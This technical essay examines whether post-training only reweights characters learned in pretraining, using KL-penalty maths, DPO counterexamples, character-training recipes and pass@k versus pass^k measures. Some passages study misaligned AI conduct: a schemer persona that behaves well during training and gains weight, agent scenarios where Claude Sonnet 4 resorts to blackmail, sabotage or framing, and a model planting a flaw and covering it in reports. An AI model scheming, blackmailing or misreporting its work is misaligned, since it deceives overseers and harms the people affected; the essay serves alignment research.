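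A stricter version of the second premise treats fine-tuning as *conditioning*, in the sense of probability theory. Each training example multiplies the weight of every hypothesis about the writer by the probability that hypothesis assigned to the example. The forum post *How does reinforcement learning affect models* describes two characters: Larry, who is rude and impulsive, and Alice, who is clever, helpful and honest. Suppose they start with equal weight, and that Alice would answer a question politely 95% of the time and Larry 20%. After one polite training example, the odds are 4.75 to 1 in Alice's favour. After ten independent examples, they are 4.75^10 to 1, or nearly six million to one.

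Real training may not update on evidence at the rate this calculation assumes. But if we take the conditioning view literally, characters who would have answered the training examples differently soon become too rare to find. The view therefore doesn't support the claim that unwanted characters can still be found after training.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) developed this approach before the persona selection model had a name. Marks and colleagues consider the strict view "somewhat too strong", partly because some internal features appear only after post-training.

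Later statements differ on how much post-training can change. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) finds that the emotional content of a text is as easy to read from a base model's internal activations as from those of its instruction-tuned version, and takes this as support for the persona selection model. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) concludes that post-training "only tunes [the persona's] volume". Both findings support the premise that characters originate in pretraining, but they don't settle whether post-training can also add or remove anything.

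The post about Larry and Alice comes closest to stating the whole inference, but accepts only part of it. It says that SFT "does not necessarily erase Larry", who remains somewhere in what the model has learned. It treats strong reinforcement learning as different because it can make a model's written reasoning harder for people to read, whereas a model that was only becoming more like Alice should keep reasoning in a human way.

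*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* also accepts that post-training selects from what the model learned in pretraining, but reaches the opposite conclusion about whether it removes the rest. It compares the model to a market where traders bet on the next token. Pretraining makes the good predictors rich, and post-training moves money between them. Traders who correspond to anything but the assistant lose their money, and the model "can no longer generate other kinds of text". The post expects large-scale RLVR to go beyond selection, since the pretraining text contains no real examples of an AI far more capable than people.

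A commenter on the persona selection post, drawing on the forecast scenario *AI 2027*, expected something in between. The commenter thought heavy reinforcement learning would gradually distort the Assistant, for instance by changing what it counts as honest, and agreed with a reply that described the result as something descended from the Assistant that resembles no character in the pretraining data.

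### What a KL penalty implies

The fifth premise, that reweighting never reaches zero, has a mathematical basis in one kind of training. Suppose that a model gives answer y to a fixed prompt with probability p₀(y) before training, and that each answer earns a reward r(y). Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty looks for new probabilities p(y) that maximise

J(p) = Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) log(p(y) / p₀(y)).

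The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence of the new probabilities from the old ones, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The solution is

p\*(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all answers and makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

To see why, take the logarithm of the solution and solve for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log(p\*(y)/p₀(y)) + β log Z. When this replaces r(y) in the objective, the terms with p₀ cancel and leave

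J(p) = β log Z − β Σ p(y) log(p(y) / p\*(y)).

The first term doesn't depend on p. The remaining sum is the KL divergence between p and p\*, which is zero if they are equal and positive otherwise, so J is highest when p = p\*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a similar short proof. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the result as a Bayesian update, with the original model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence.

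Here is the formula applied to three kinds of answer, with β = 1:

| Answer | Old share | Reward | exp(reward) | Old share × exp(reward) | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.575 |
| B | 0.09 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | 0.425 |
| C | 0.01 | −4 | 0.018 | 0.00018 | 0.0001 |

The products add up to Z = 1.565. Answer C's share falls from one in 100 to about one in 8,500, but it is still positive. The chance of seeing C at least once in 256 samples falls from 92% to 3%, yet a service that gave a million answers to this prompt would still produce it more than a hundred times. The training has not changed the order of the three answers, so "reordering" is a poor name for what it does.

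How reassuring these numbers are for a developer depends on β. With β = 0.1 and the same rewards, the new share of C is about 10^−27. At a billion answers per second, the first C would take roughly 30 billion years to appear on average. Training has removed C for any practical purpose, although the formula still gives it a positive probability.

Without the penalty, even the mathematical guarantee no longer holds. Korbak and colleagues show that the optimum then puts all probability on the answers with the highest reward, here B. They also discuss a hard constraint, such as a ban on curse words, which sets the probability of every offending answer to zero and rescales the others. A network can only approximate this, because it never outputs an exact zero. A program that discards offending answers and samples again can enforce the ban exactly, if it recognises all of them.

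Actual training also departs from the formula. The formula describes the best possible result, which a finite training run may never reach. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't explain how reward grows with distance from the original model during RLHF. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models*, an explicit penalty on this distance often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance. Many RLVR recipes leave the penalty out, and DPO, which is derived from the same formula, can produce a different model from the one the formula describes.

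### From answers to characters

The formula concerns answers, while the conclusion of the argument concerns characters. To connect them, one can write the base model as a mixture:

p₀(y | x) = Σ w(c | x) × P(y | x, c), summed over characters c.

Here w(c | x) is the weight of character c on prompt x, and P(y | x, c) is the probability that this character gives answer y. *R²A* (2026) decomposes a model's output this way, calling the first factor selection and the second realization. The decomposition describes behaviour and does not require each character to have its own part of the network. Different sets of characters can add up to the same answer probabilities, so those probabilities alone do not determine which characters a model has.

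Now apply the KL formula to the mixture. For each character, let Z_c be the average of exp(r/β) over the answers that this character would give. The character's weight is multiplied by Z_c / Z, so characters whose answers earn more reward gain weight. But the probability of each answer *within* a character changes as well, from P(y | x, c) to

P(y | x, c) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z_c.

Training therefore changes how each character behaves, unless all the answers the character might give earn the same reward. For example, Larry and Alice start with equal weight. Larry answers rudely 80% of the time and Alice 5% of the time. A polite answer earns 0, a rude one earns −4, and β = 1.

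| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Larry's weight | 50% | 18% |
| Larry's answers that are rude | 80% | 7% |
| Alice's answers that are rude | 5% | 0.1% |
| All answers that are rude | 42.5% | 1.3% |

If training had changed only the weights, with Larry as rude as ever at 18%, about 19% of all answers would still be rude. Most of the remaining improvement comes from Larry behaving differently. Whether he is still the same character is partly a matter of definition, but the formula does not support the claim that Larry is unchanged and only appears less often.

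Measurements on real models also suggest that training does more than strengthen or weaken all persona effects together. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) examined how much a persona changes a model's answers at different stages of training. Training could make a model more responsive to personas overall but less responsive to a particular attribute, though the effects generally kept their direction. A separate factor for each attribute and task predicted answers to 45 new questions better than one shared factor did. The evidence was strongest for the OLMo-3 models and more mixed for the others.

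A second, more worrying consequence of the mixture formula is that training does not change the odds between two characters who would give the same answers to the training prompts with the same probabilities, because they have the same Z_c. Suppose the base model gives a weight of 50% to a sincere helper, 1% to a schemer who acts exactly like the helper during training, and 49% to Larry-like characters. If the helper's and the schemer's answers all earn 0 and the others' all earn −4, then after training with β = 1 the helper has 96% and the schemer 1.9%. Training has nearly doubled the weight of a character that the developers would most like to remove, so the claim that unwanted characters become less likely is false in this case.

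Marks and colleagues give an example of how similar behaviour can have different sources. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a dishonest Alice, or it could switch to Bob, who honestly doesn't know, whenever the Olympics come up. The denials would look alike, but we would have reason to expect lies about other subjects only if the model had learned to play a dishonest Alice.

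The forum post *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues that similar or even identical behaviour in training can lead to very different outcomes in use, depending on what motivated it. A second post, *From personas to intentions: towards a science of motivations*, adds that sampling more behaviour from the same range of prompts cannot distinguish such motives. It proposes looking inside the model and creating situations in which the motives would lead to different actions.

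The third consequence is that the formula does not determine how training affects prompts outside the training set, because Z and the weights depend on the prompt and nothing in the formula links one prompt to another. If a model stored a separate table of probabilities for each prompt, training on cooking questions would leave its answers about tax unchanged. Real models do carry over what they learn, because every prompt uses the same parameters, but how far has to be measured.

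On a trained prompt, for instance, the formula never lowers the probability of an answer that earns the highest reward. Yet ProRL stopped solving a test problem that its starting model had sometimes solved. To cover untrained prompts, the conditioning view adds an assumption that does not follow from the formula, namely that the Assistant's traits are largely the same from prompt to prompt. Under that assumption, polite answers about cookery are also evidence against Larry on tax questions.

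*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) tested how using SFT to train a persona on some prompts affects a model's behavior on others. When training updated the whole model, the persona's rates on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of prompt were often linearly related after a standard statistical transformation. The slope depended on which layers the training changed. Updating only a few early layers made an unsafe persona spread more readily to unfamiliar prompts than updating only a few later ones. The formula has no term for layers, so two training runs with the same results on the trained prompts can have different results on other prompts.

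### What it means for a character to be in the model

Whether training only reorders characters depends on what counts as already present in the model. If a character is present whenever it is in the model's support, meaning that the model gives it nonzero probability, then every character that can appear in text is present in every model, before and after any training. The same is true of a correct proof of every provable theorem, so support alone proves nothing about character.

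In an online discussion of the pass@k results, one participant argued that if reinforcement learning only teaches a model to do in one attempt what it could already do in k, its benefits must soon reach a ceiling. Another replied that a base model can produce any text given enough samples, so doing this for an extremely large k would be a considerable achievement.

For example, the second participant had o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, write a short script, and measured how likely the text was under GPT-4's base model. The script's average log probability per token was −0.90, higher than the −1.87 for text that the base model itself generated from the same question, even though o4-mini is much better at programming. This is only one script, and an average can hide a few very improbable tokens, but it shows that a stronger model's work can be quite probable under a weaker one.

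The first participant responded by distinguishing a network from the algorithm it has learned. A network trained to be a calculator still gives the word "duck" a tiny probability after "2 + 2 =", but no step of the calculation leads to that word, so its appearance would be an accident. Similarly, one could force a model, token by token, to output a mathematical proof from the year 3000, even if none of the model's own reasoning leads to it. As k grows, the new outputs at first include unlikely but genuine reasoning, and beyond some point they are all accidents. On this account, reinforcement learning can select among the lines of reasoning but cannot build on the accidents.

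The second participant pointed out that the pass@k results do not test this account. Reinforcement learning also works in rounds. Once one round has made a rare line of reasoning common, the next can build on it and reinforce something that was rarer still. After many rounds, the model may have moved well beyond what its original algorithm was likely to produce. The factory puzzles that Sun and colleagues used may be an example.

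The distinction suggests a stricter meaning of "contains" for the argument about character. A base model contains a harmful character if it has learned something that generates the character's words from the character's traits and goals, in both new and familiar situations. A positive probability for each harmful sentence is not enough. The same standard applies after safety training, when a threat that appears once in a billion samples might come from a surviving character or might be an accident like "duck". Neither participant offered a way to find the boundary between the two.

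A small change to a model's parameters can also produce a behaviour that appears in none of its samples. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added small random changes to the parameters of pretrained models and measured how often this improved performance on a task. Such improvements became more common as models grew from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Most of the changed models were better at one task and worse at others. Combining the answers of the 50 best of many random versions by vote often matched or beat standard reinforcement learning with the same training compute. However, some of the gain came from better formatting, and the vote required 50 answers per question.

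Gan and Isola tested skills, not characters. If characters behave similarly, an unwanted one could appear too rarely for any sampling test to find, yet the parameters that produce it could be so close to the model's current ones that a little further training would bring it back. Anyone who claims that training has removed a character must therefore specify what kind of search failed to find it.

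### Three conclusions in one

The claim that training "only reorders" characters combines three conclusions: nothing new appears, nothing is removed, and only the ranking changes. They need different evidence. For reasoning, question-by-question counts separate the first two. For a later version of ProRL, with between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per question depending on the benchmark, Wu and colleagues found:

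| | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both models succeeded | 2,388 |
| Only the trained model succeeded | 48 |
| Only the starting model succeeded | 175 |
| Neither succeeded | 793 |

The 48 gains are evidence against "nothing new appears" and the 175 losses against "nothing is removed", although some of each may be luck. The pass@k crossover that gave rise to the argument is itself a sign of loss. Totals can hide both gains and losses. On one set of language questions, a 7B model and its trained version each solved 12, but only 10 were the same.

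For character, the conclusion that training adds nothing new would be partly reassuring. Marks and colleagues expect that if the persona selection model holds, dangerous behaviour will come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, which researchers can look for. This would not show that any of those traits survive training. The conclusion that training removes nothing is more alarming, and supporting it requires evidence that a specific unwanted character can still be brought back after training, by a stated method and with a stated amount of effort.

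The conclusion that only the ranking changes is the strongest, because it implies the other two and also requires each character to stay the same. If it is true, a prompt that restores Larry's weight should bring back the original Larry, who is rude four times out of five. If training has also changed Larry, the same prompt might produce a character who is still called Larry but is usually polite.

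## How preference rewards differ from checkable answers

The pass@k experiments mostly tested reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program compares a model's final answer with a known one. No program can do this for kindness or honesty, so developers train character with another model's judgments and with written examples of the character they want. These can change a model in ways that a pass or fail mark cannot.

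### What each reward responds to

A verifier for mathematics checks only the final answer, so a polite solution and an insulting one earn the same reward if they reach the same number. DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model purely on rule-based rewards of this kind, and the model mixed languages in its answers. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek then used imitation and preference training in the later stages of R1 to improve its language. A verifier can also check how a model answers, but only as far as someone can write a rule for it. For example, one reproduction of R1 added a point for the correct format and subtracted one for the wrong one.

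A preference model reads the whole answer and gives it a score on a continuous scale. A judge model with a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, can do the same. This matters most where no answer is fully right. GRPO turns each reward into an *advantage*:

(reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If every answer in a group is wrong on a mathematics problem, the group gives no signal, but a judge's scores can differ even among poor answers. Suppose a user asks whether a business plan is sound, and a judge scores the model's four evasive answers at 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5. Their advantages are −1.26, −0.63, 0.63 and 1.26. Training moves the model towards the least evasive answer, although none of the four is frank, and the next batch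 may contain a franker one.

This difference weakens the case that pass@k results about reasoning carry over to character. Partial credit let the model start learning the factory puzzles of Sun and colleagues, and a preference score gives partial credit on every prompt.

Partial credit only helps if there are intermediate answers to reward. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes a worst case from earlier proofs with only two possible answers. The starting model is unlikely to produce the better one even once, and a reward can't favour an answer that the model never produces.

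The same limit applies to penalties, and here it supports the inference about character. If a model writes a threat once in 100,000 answers, a training run may contain few or no threats for the judge to penalize. Threats then become rarer only if what the model learns from other answers carries over to them.

### How a slight preference becomes a near-certainty

The usual formula linking a reward model's scores to judges' choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. In terms of odds, it is

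odds that a judge prefers A to B = e^(r_A − r_B),

where r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If 60% of judges prefer A, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight β then multiplies the model's own odds between the two answers by e^((r_A − r_B)/β), which is 1.5^(1/β). With β = 0.1, the favoured answer gains a factor of 1.5^10, or about 58. A model that used to give the two answers equally often now gives A about 98% of the time, although four judges in ten prefer B.

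In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove the general result for two answers under both RLHF and DPO. If a share p of raters prefers an answer, its probability at the optimum is proportional to its old probability times p^(1/β). They say β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises p to a power between 10 and 100. The table shows the effect at β = 0.1 on a model that starts with equal probabilities.

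| Raters who prefer A | Odds of A to B after training | Share of B after training | Chance of seeing B in 256 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58 to 1 | 1.7% | 99% |
| 80% | about a million to 1 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| 99% | about 10^20 to 1 | about 10^−18 % | practically none |

Sharpening is a form of reweighting, so it fits the first half of the inference, that training changes the probabilities of what is already there. But it counts against the second half, because if a judge rejects cruel answers 99 times in 100, a model trained to the optimum would give them too rarely for anyone to find on the training prompts.

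A verifier gives every correct answer the same reward, so with a KL penalty the ideal result leaves the relative odds of correct answers unchanged. A preference reward changes the odds between any two answers with different scores, even if both are acceptable. Slocum and colleagues give the example of a geometry problem that only coordinate methods can solve. If 60% of the preferred answers in the training data use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates, the trained model may try constructions every time and fail.

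To measure the effect, they compared DPO with their own method, Soft Preference Learning, which splits the KL penalty in two. One part rewards variety and the other keeps the model close to the reference model, so a developer can strengthen the first without weakening the second. They trained a 7B Mistral model with each method and drew 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. They plotted each of three measures of variety against each of three measures of quality, and on all nine plots their method gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised sampling temperature. When asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative, the DPO model kept using the same doctor's name and family relationship.

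They also sampled 128 attempts at each of 200 problems from two mathematics benchmarks. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On hard problems, the more varied models scored lower with few attempts but overtook DPO as the number of attempts grew. On the hardest grade-school problems, the new method was 10% ahead after 128 attempts and had matched DPO's 128-attempt score after 84.

The same crossover appeared in the reasoning experiments. This strengthens the case that their results carry over, since preference training also seems to give up rare solutions for reliable ones. But the curves compare two trained models and leave out the model before preference training. The team did test that earlier model on multiple-choice questions, where DPO made the model's confidence a worse guide to its accuracy.

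The result is limited evidence about character for two further reasons. First, the experiments measure variety in wording, opinions and methods of solution, and a loss of variety in these doesn't show whether a model has lost any characters. Second, some of the disagreement among raters is error. Raters disagreed on about 37% of the comparisons in the dataset used for the first experiment, and Slocum and colleagues note that much of this is probably noise. Where it is, sharpening corrects mistakes rather than suppressing a real minority view.

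### How DPO can leave the reference model's support

Under the formula for KL-penalised training, an answer with zero probability before training still has zero probability afterwards. DPO is derived from the same formula, but it can break this rule. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) gives a counterexample with three answers, which Zeng and colleagues restate.

The reference model gives answers A and B half the probability each and never gives C. The data contain a single comparison, in which A beats B. Writing p₀ for the old probabilities and p for the new ones, DPO minimises

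−log σ(β log(p(A)/p₀(A)) − β log(p(B)/p₀(B))),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Since p₀(A) and p₀(B) are equal, they cancel, and the loss depends only on the ratio of p(A) to p(B). The loss falls towards zero as that ratio grows, and the ratio grows without limit as p(B) shrinks to zero, whatever positive value p(A) has. Nothing in the loss refers to C.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
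| Optimum of RLHF | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One of many optima of DPO | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |

RLHF keeps the probability of C, an answer the reference model never gives, at zero because any higher probability would make the KL penalty infinite. DPO doesn't guarantee this when the developer minimises its loss on a limited set of pairs. It can move 90% of the probability to C even if no judge saw that answer.

The example weakens the case for applying pass@k results to character and dispositions, because it shows that post-training can optimise something like this formula and still do more than reweight. It doesn't show how often real models behave this way. A real network gives every text some probability and uses the same parameters for different answers, so the probability of C would rise or fall along with that of similar texts. If the preference pairs did not cover an unwanted kind of answer, the extra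 probability could go to it as easily as to a good one.

One remedy is to draw fresh pairs from the current model, so that if it starts to give answer C, C soon appears in the comparisons. Kim and colleagues prove that this version of DPO also learns faster, under simplifying assumptions that include a judge who follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. With large enough batches, its error shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, while a method limited to pairs from the starting model improves much more slowly. Each round brings the model closer to the target, so the next pairs contain more of the answers that matter.

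The target in this proof is still the optimum of the KL formula, so the model ends up with reweighted probabilities. But training reaches that optimum through answers that the starting model would seldom have produced. A few hundred samples from the starting model are therefore a poor guide to what several rounds of preference training can make common.

### How developers train character

Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024) was the first public account of character training at a large developer. The training aimed to go beyond avoiding harm and give Claude traits such as curiosity and truthfulness without unkindness. It used a variant of constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers by written principles. Claude wrote answers with the list of traits in view and then, as Askell described, ranked them by how well they fit a trait. Anthropic trained a preference model on the rankings.

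The written principles have since grown into long documents. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for Claude, and plays a central part in training. Other published training methods also start from a constitution and differ mainly in how they turn it into training text.

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, published the first open implementation. They wrote constitutions for 11 personas, among them a humorous one, a loving one and a malicious one. Each constitution has about ten statements in the first person, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease". They then trained three small models that other developers had already tuned to follow instructions:

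1. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered a set of prompts with the constitution in its instructions. The small model answered the same prompts without it.
2. DPO trained the small model to prefer the larger model's answers to its own.
3. The resulting model wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained it on these.

In the second step, every preferred answer comes from another model, GLM. Maiya and colleagues also added a loss term that directly raises the probability of the preferred answers, as SFT would. In the three-answer example, such a term would stop probability from moving to C, because it pushes A towards 1. Here it pushes the small model towards GLM's answers, which the small model might rarely have written itself. The average correlation between the three small models' rankings of about 150 traits rose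 from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after. We would expect this if all three were learning one character from the same teacher and constitution, but models that each already contained a similar character could also converge.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's more recent approach. Anthropic first trains the model on synthetic documents, which are model-written texts in the style of pretraining data, such as articles about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. It then uses SFT on answers to difficult questions, followed by reinforcement learning in varied settings.

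One of their experiments comes close to testing a pass or fail reward for character. They used scenarios in which an AI agent can reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of them. The team generated about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios, kept only those in which the model behaved well, and trained it to imitate them. This lowered the rate only to 15%. They then generated transcripts with added instructions that made the model discuss ethics and values more often, and deleted the instructions before training. They applied the same pass or fail filter, but the best version lowered the rate to about 3%. The model behaved acceptably in both sets of transcripts, but the sets differed in the reasons it gave, which a check on actions alone would not have rewarded.

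In another dataset, users ask for advice about their own ethical dilemmas. Claude drafts an answer, then rewrites it while referring to the relevant part of the constitution. Training on the rewritten answers reduced misbehaviour in the agent scenarios to about 1%, compared with 19% without the rewriting step.

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote and revised these answers itself, so it could already produce them, but it would seldom have done so in reply to the user's message alone. Training on the answers teaches the model to do without instructions what it could already do with them, which researchers call *context distillation*. The behaviour could therefore look new in a pass@k test that uses only the user's message before and after training, even though the model would have shown it before training with the constitution in the prompt.

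Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, combined the same three stages to train gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. Their constitutions have five rules, one of which is to prefer six particular cheeses. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote documents about the rules. The model then answered questions with the constitution in its prompt, and SFT trained it to give the answers that followed the constitution without that prompt. Finally, 60 steps of GRPO rewarded answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged to fit the constitution.

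The model rarely chose the listed cheeses over the alternatives before training, and almost always did afterwards. Because it sometimes chose them before training, training could have only reweighted choices it already made. The explanations are harder to describe as reweighting. When asked for its reasons, a model whose constitution said only that the rules were binding cited its constitution, while a model whose constitution justified the rules by American interests cited those interests.

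| Recipe | Text the model imitates | Text that a judge compares or scores |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | None described | Its own answers, written with the traits in view |
| Maiya and colleagues | Answers from GLM 4.5 Air, then its own reflections and conversations | GLM's answers against its own |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Model-written documents and stories, then rewritten answers | Its own answers during reinforcement learning |
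| Khursheed and colleagues | Documents from Claude Opus 4.6, then its own answers with the constitution in view | Its own answers during reinforcement learning |

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) also uses constitutions that describe who the model is, and mentions RLVR and online learning only as possible additions. One model, Gemma, needed more than about two million tokens of this training before it improved. Reinforcement learning has a larger role in OpenAI's training on beneficial traits, but most of these recipes rely heavily on imitation.

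Of the differences in training, the source of the text does the most to make the pass@k results less likely to carry over to character. RLVR learns only from what the current model samples, which is the main reason to expect it to stay near the base model. Much of character training imitates text that the base model did not sample, and in the reasoning experiments imitating a stronger model could widen coverage, so we can't infer from RLVR that such training adds nothing. Imitation also gives little evidence about whether training removes behaviours, because a model can learn from thousands of kind answers without ever producing a cruel one for training to penalise.

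### The same model under both rewards

Differences between RLVR and preference training are hard to isolate because developers usually change the prompts together with the reward. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) varies them separately. Each run trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts, with the same algorithm and number of steps. The prompts were competition mathematics, questions from many subjects with known answers, or ordinary chat requests. The reward came either from a verifier or from a model trained on human preferences, which had no access to reference answers.

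They tested the results on mathematics (MATH500), programming (HumanEval) and conversation (AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard). On the two conversation benchmarks, a judge model compares answers with those of a GPT-4 model. All figures are percentages.

| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
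| Mathematics, preference model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects, verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Many subjects, preference model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, preference model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on chat prompts, only 4.4% of which concerned mathematics or statistics, raised MATH500 scores nearly as much as training on mathematics with a verifier. Mathematics training led to slightly higher scores on the harder AIME competition problems (14.3% against 11.7%).

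Mathematics training improved conversation, but much less than chat training did. Much of that improvement may come from learning to finish an answer. On Arena-Hard, the base model hit the length limit on 25.6% of prompts, compared with 3.2% for the model trained on mathematics with a verifier. When Yin and colleagues started from a Llama model that already followed instructions, training with a verifier left its Arena-Hard score between 25.0% and 27.2%, close to the initial 26.0%. Chat training with the preference model raised the score to 45.9%.

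The choice of reward mattered little on mathematics prompts, where there is little to judge beyond the answer. On questions from many subjects, replacing the verifier with the preference model added 12.7 points on AlpacaEval 2. Chat training still had an advantage after controlling for length and formatting, and also with a second judge, although that judge gave all the models lower scores.

Yin and colleagues also computed pass@k on 90 AIME problems. With 32 attempts per problem, the base model solved 30, the model trained on mathematics with a verifier solved 35, and the model trained on chat solved 33. The base model did not overtake the trained models overall, but 32 attempts may be too few to show whether it would. On the 30 problems from 2026, the base model solved 11 and the two trained models solved 9 and 8.

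These results strengthen the case that pass@k findings about skills carry over to preference rewards. A preference reward that never checked answers improved mathematics nearly as much as a reward based only on checking them, which is easy to explain if both brought out abilities the base model already had. The preference model may also have learned to recognise correct reasoning, which would make the two rewards more similar than they appear.

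The results weaken the case that pass@k findings about reasoning carry over to a model's manner. Models with almost the same mathematics scores differed by more than 30 points on AlpacaEval 2, so the effect of training with a verifier on a model's mathematics is a poor guide to the effect of training with a preference model on its conversation. Neither conversation benchmark tests for honesty or malice, and character could respond differently from both mathematics and conversation.

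### What the KL penalty holds in place

Preference training usually keeps a KL penalty, which many RLVR recipes drop. Maiya and colleagues, for example, used DPO with β = 0.1 and added a separate KL penalty on each token. This difference supports extending pass@k results to character, because the reweighting formula may describe character training better than it describes reasoning training.

The KL penalty protects unwanted characters less than this suggests. If two answers start out equally likely and 80% of raters reject one of them, training with β = 0.1 reduces that answer's probability to one in a million, and β is often smaller. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, adding a KL penalty to RLVR did not preserve the base model's rarer solutions. Some preference training omits the penalty. Yin and colleagues set it to zero in every run, including those with the preference model.

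The choice of reference model matters even more. In the standard procedure, as Zeng and colleagues describe it, the penalty measures distance from a model that has already been through SFT. Recipes like that of Khursheed and colleagues train the model on documents and example answers before reinforcement learning. A penalty in the last stage would keep the model close to the character those two stages produced, however far that character was from the base model's behavior.

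## Why a disposition is not a task with one right answer

Pass@k suits mathematics and code because a checker can search the k answers for a correct one. If a model writes a hundred programs and one works, unit tests find it, and the other 99 waste only computing time. But someone who asks an assistant whether a contract is safe to sign gets one answer, so an honest answer that the model would have given on another try is no use to them. Seeing a hundred answers would hardly help, because someone who needs to ask probably can't tell which ones are honest.

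To judge a model's character, a developer needs to know how often the model behaves well and how bad its rare failures are. Pass@k at large k measures neither, which weakens the case for applying pass@k results about reasoning to character.

### At least one success, or no failures

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) sets pass@k beside a stricter measure, pass^k, which is the probability that all k attempts succeed. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, then

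pass^k = p^k.

Suppose a model behaves well 99% of the time. Its pass@100 is practically 100%, since the chance of 100 failures in a row is 10^−200. Its pass^100, the chance that it behaves well in all 100 cases, is 0.99^100, or 37%. A model that behaves well only half the time also has a pass@100 of practically 100%, but its pass^100 is below 10^−30. To have a pass^100 of 99%, a model can fail only about once in 10,000 cases.

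The gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time is large even on tasks with a clear right outcome. Li, Ko and colleagues (*One Success Isn't Reliability*, 2026) built 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund, and ran each model 20 times on every task. Programs then checked the company's records for missing, wrong or extra changes. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 51.7% of attempts. It completed 89.4% of the tasks at least once, but only 10.9% of them all 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts and completed 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times, so it led Qwen by about 15 points on single attempts and by almost 37 points on completing a task every time.

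"At least one in k" does suit the question of whether a persistent person can get a harmful answer, because that person can keep asking and act as the checker, recognising the answer when it comes. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. For Olmo-3-7B the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. These results support part of the inference about character, because harmful answers often survived safety training at rates that repeated sampling could detect, but they don't show that a harmful character produced those answers.

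Neither pass@k nor pass^k accounts for how severe a failure is. A model that is curt once in a thousand conversations scores the same as one that deletes a customer's files once in a thousand.

### Two models that single answers cannot tell apart

Imaginary model A gives a bad answer 1% of the time, independently at every turn. Imaginary model B usually behaves well, but in a random 1% of conversations a bad character answers every turn. A tester who opens a new conversation for every question gets 1% bad answers from both. Their pass@k curves are identical, whether the tester counts good answers or bad ones, and drawing more samples this way doesn't distinguish the models.

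Conversations of 20 turns do separate them:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answers among fresh single answers | 1% | 1% |
| Chance of at least one bad answer in 100 fresh ones | 63% | 63% |
| 20-turn conversations with at least one bad answer | 18% | 1% |
| Average number of bad answers in those conversations | 1.1 | 20 |
| Chance that the answer after a bad one is also bad | 1% | 100% |

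In a million such conversations, each model gives about 200,000 bad answers. A's bad answers occur in about 182,000 conversations, and B's occur in only 10,000. If a tester counts conversations with any failure, A looks 18 times worse. But suppose that serious damage takes five bad steps in a row, such as planting a flaw in a program and then covering for it in four reports. Over any five consecutive turns, A would do this once in ten billion times and B once in a hundred.

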